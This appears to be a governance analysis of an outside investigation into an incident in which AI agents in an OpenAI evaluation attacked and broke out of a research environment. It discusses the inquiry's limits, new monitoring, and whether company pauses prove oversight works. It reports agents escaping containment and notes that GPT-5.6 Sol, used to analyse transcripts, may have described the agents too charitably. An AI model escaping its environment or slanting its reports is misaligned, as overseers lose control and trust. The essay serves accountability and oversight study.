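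The investigators had plenty of material on the questions within scope. Over six days at OpenAI, they analysed about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the models' written reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI had planned for two days but twice invited the investigators back and gave them more data. The investigators substantially revised their findings each time.

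The investigators could not run their own experiments on the prototype behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had withdrawn it from use. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although Sol had taken part in the attack. They found mistakes in Sol's work and thought it may have described the agents too charitably. They saw no sign that Sol had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

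OpenAI could redact any information that wasn't already public. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they marked.

The choice of questions matters more for governance than these limits do. None of the seven questions covers who at OpenAI knew about the earlier warnings, who could have stopped the evaluation, or what the Safety Advisory Group did. The dates were also unhelpful. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards, so the investigators had little from the week in which staff let the evaluation continue. The agreed period also ended a week before OpenAI discovered the attack.

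The public has an independent account of what the agents did, but the only account of the staff's actions comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their task. Forlini notes that OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The investigators partly fill this gap by explaining that the instructions allowed only one specified way of solving each task.

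A second investigation could cover the missing part without access to any model. It would need the on-call log from 27 June, the messages between responders and their managers, and any Safety Advisory Group minutes from June to September.

### What a pause can prove

A pause after an attack is not enough to establish that a company's safety governance worked, because the pause could have several causes. A safety committee may have demanded it, the chief executive may have worried about customers, regulators or a lawsuit, or engineers may have had no choice because they couldn't safely use a system that agents had just broken out of.

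It does show that the company can stop. OpenAI says that securing its research environments involved "great cost and delays", and its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. Anthropic also interrupted training on unreleased models. These decisions count against the view that competition makes any pause by a single company impossible. They are weaker evidence about long pauses, because a company that expects to resume within weeks isn't giving up its competitive position.

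Before crediting a governance section with a pause, an outsider would want evidence that the company would have acted differently without it. A written objection from the Safety Advisory Group, dated before the attack became public, would help, as would proof that management wanted to continue and a committee stopped it. Decisions made without outside scrutiny are especially useful evidence because public pressure can't explain them. By that test, what happened on 27 June counts against OpenAI, although staff knew of no outside victim at the time and had less reason for alarm than in July.

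The known cases are also a biased sample. Companies have good reason to announce that they paused, but when an executive refuses an engineer's request to pause, that request normally stays private unless something goes wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic could correct this by publishing each year how many times staff or advisers asked to stop a test, a training run or a release, and how often the company agreed.
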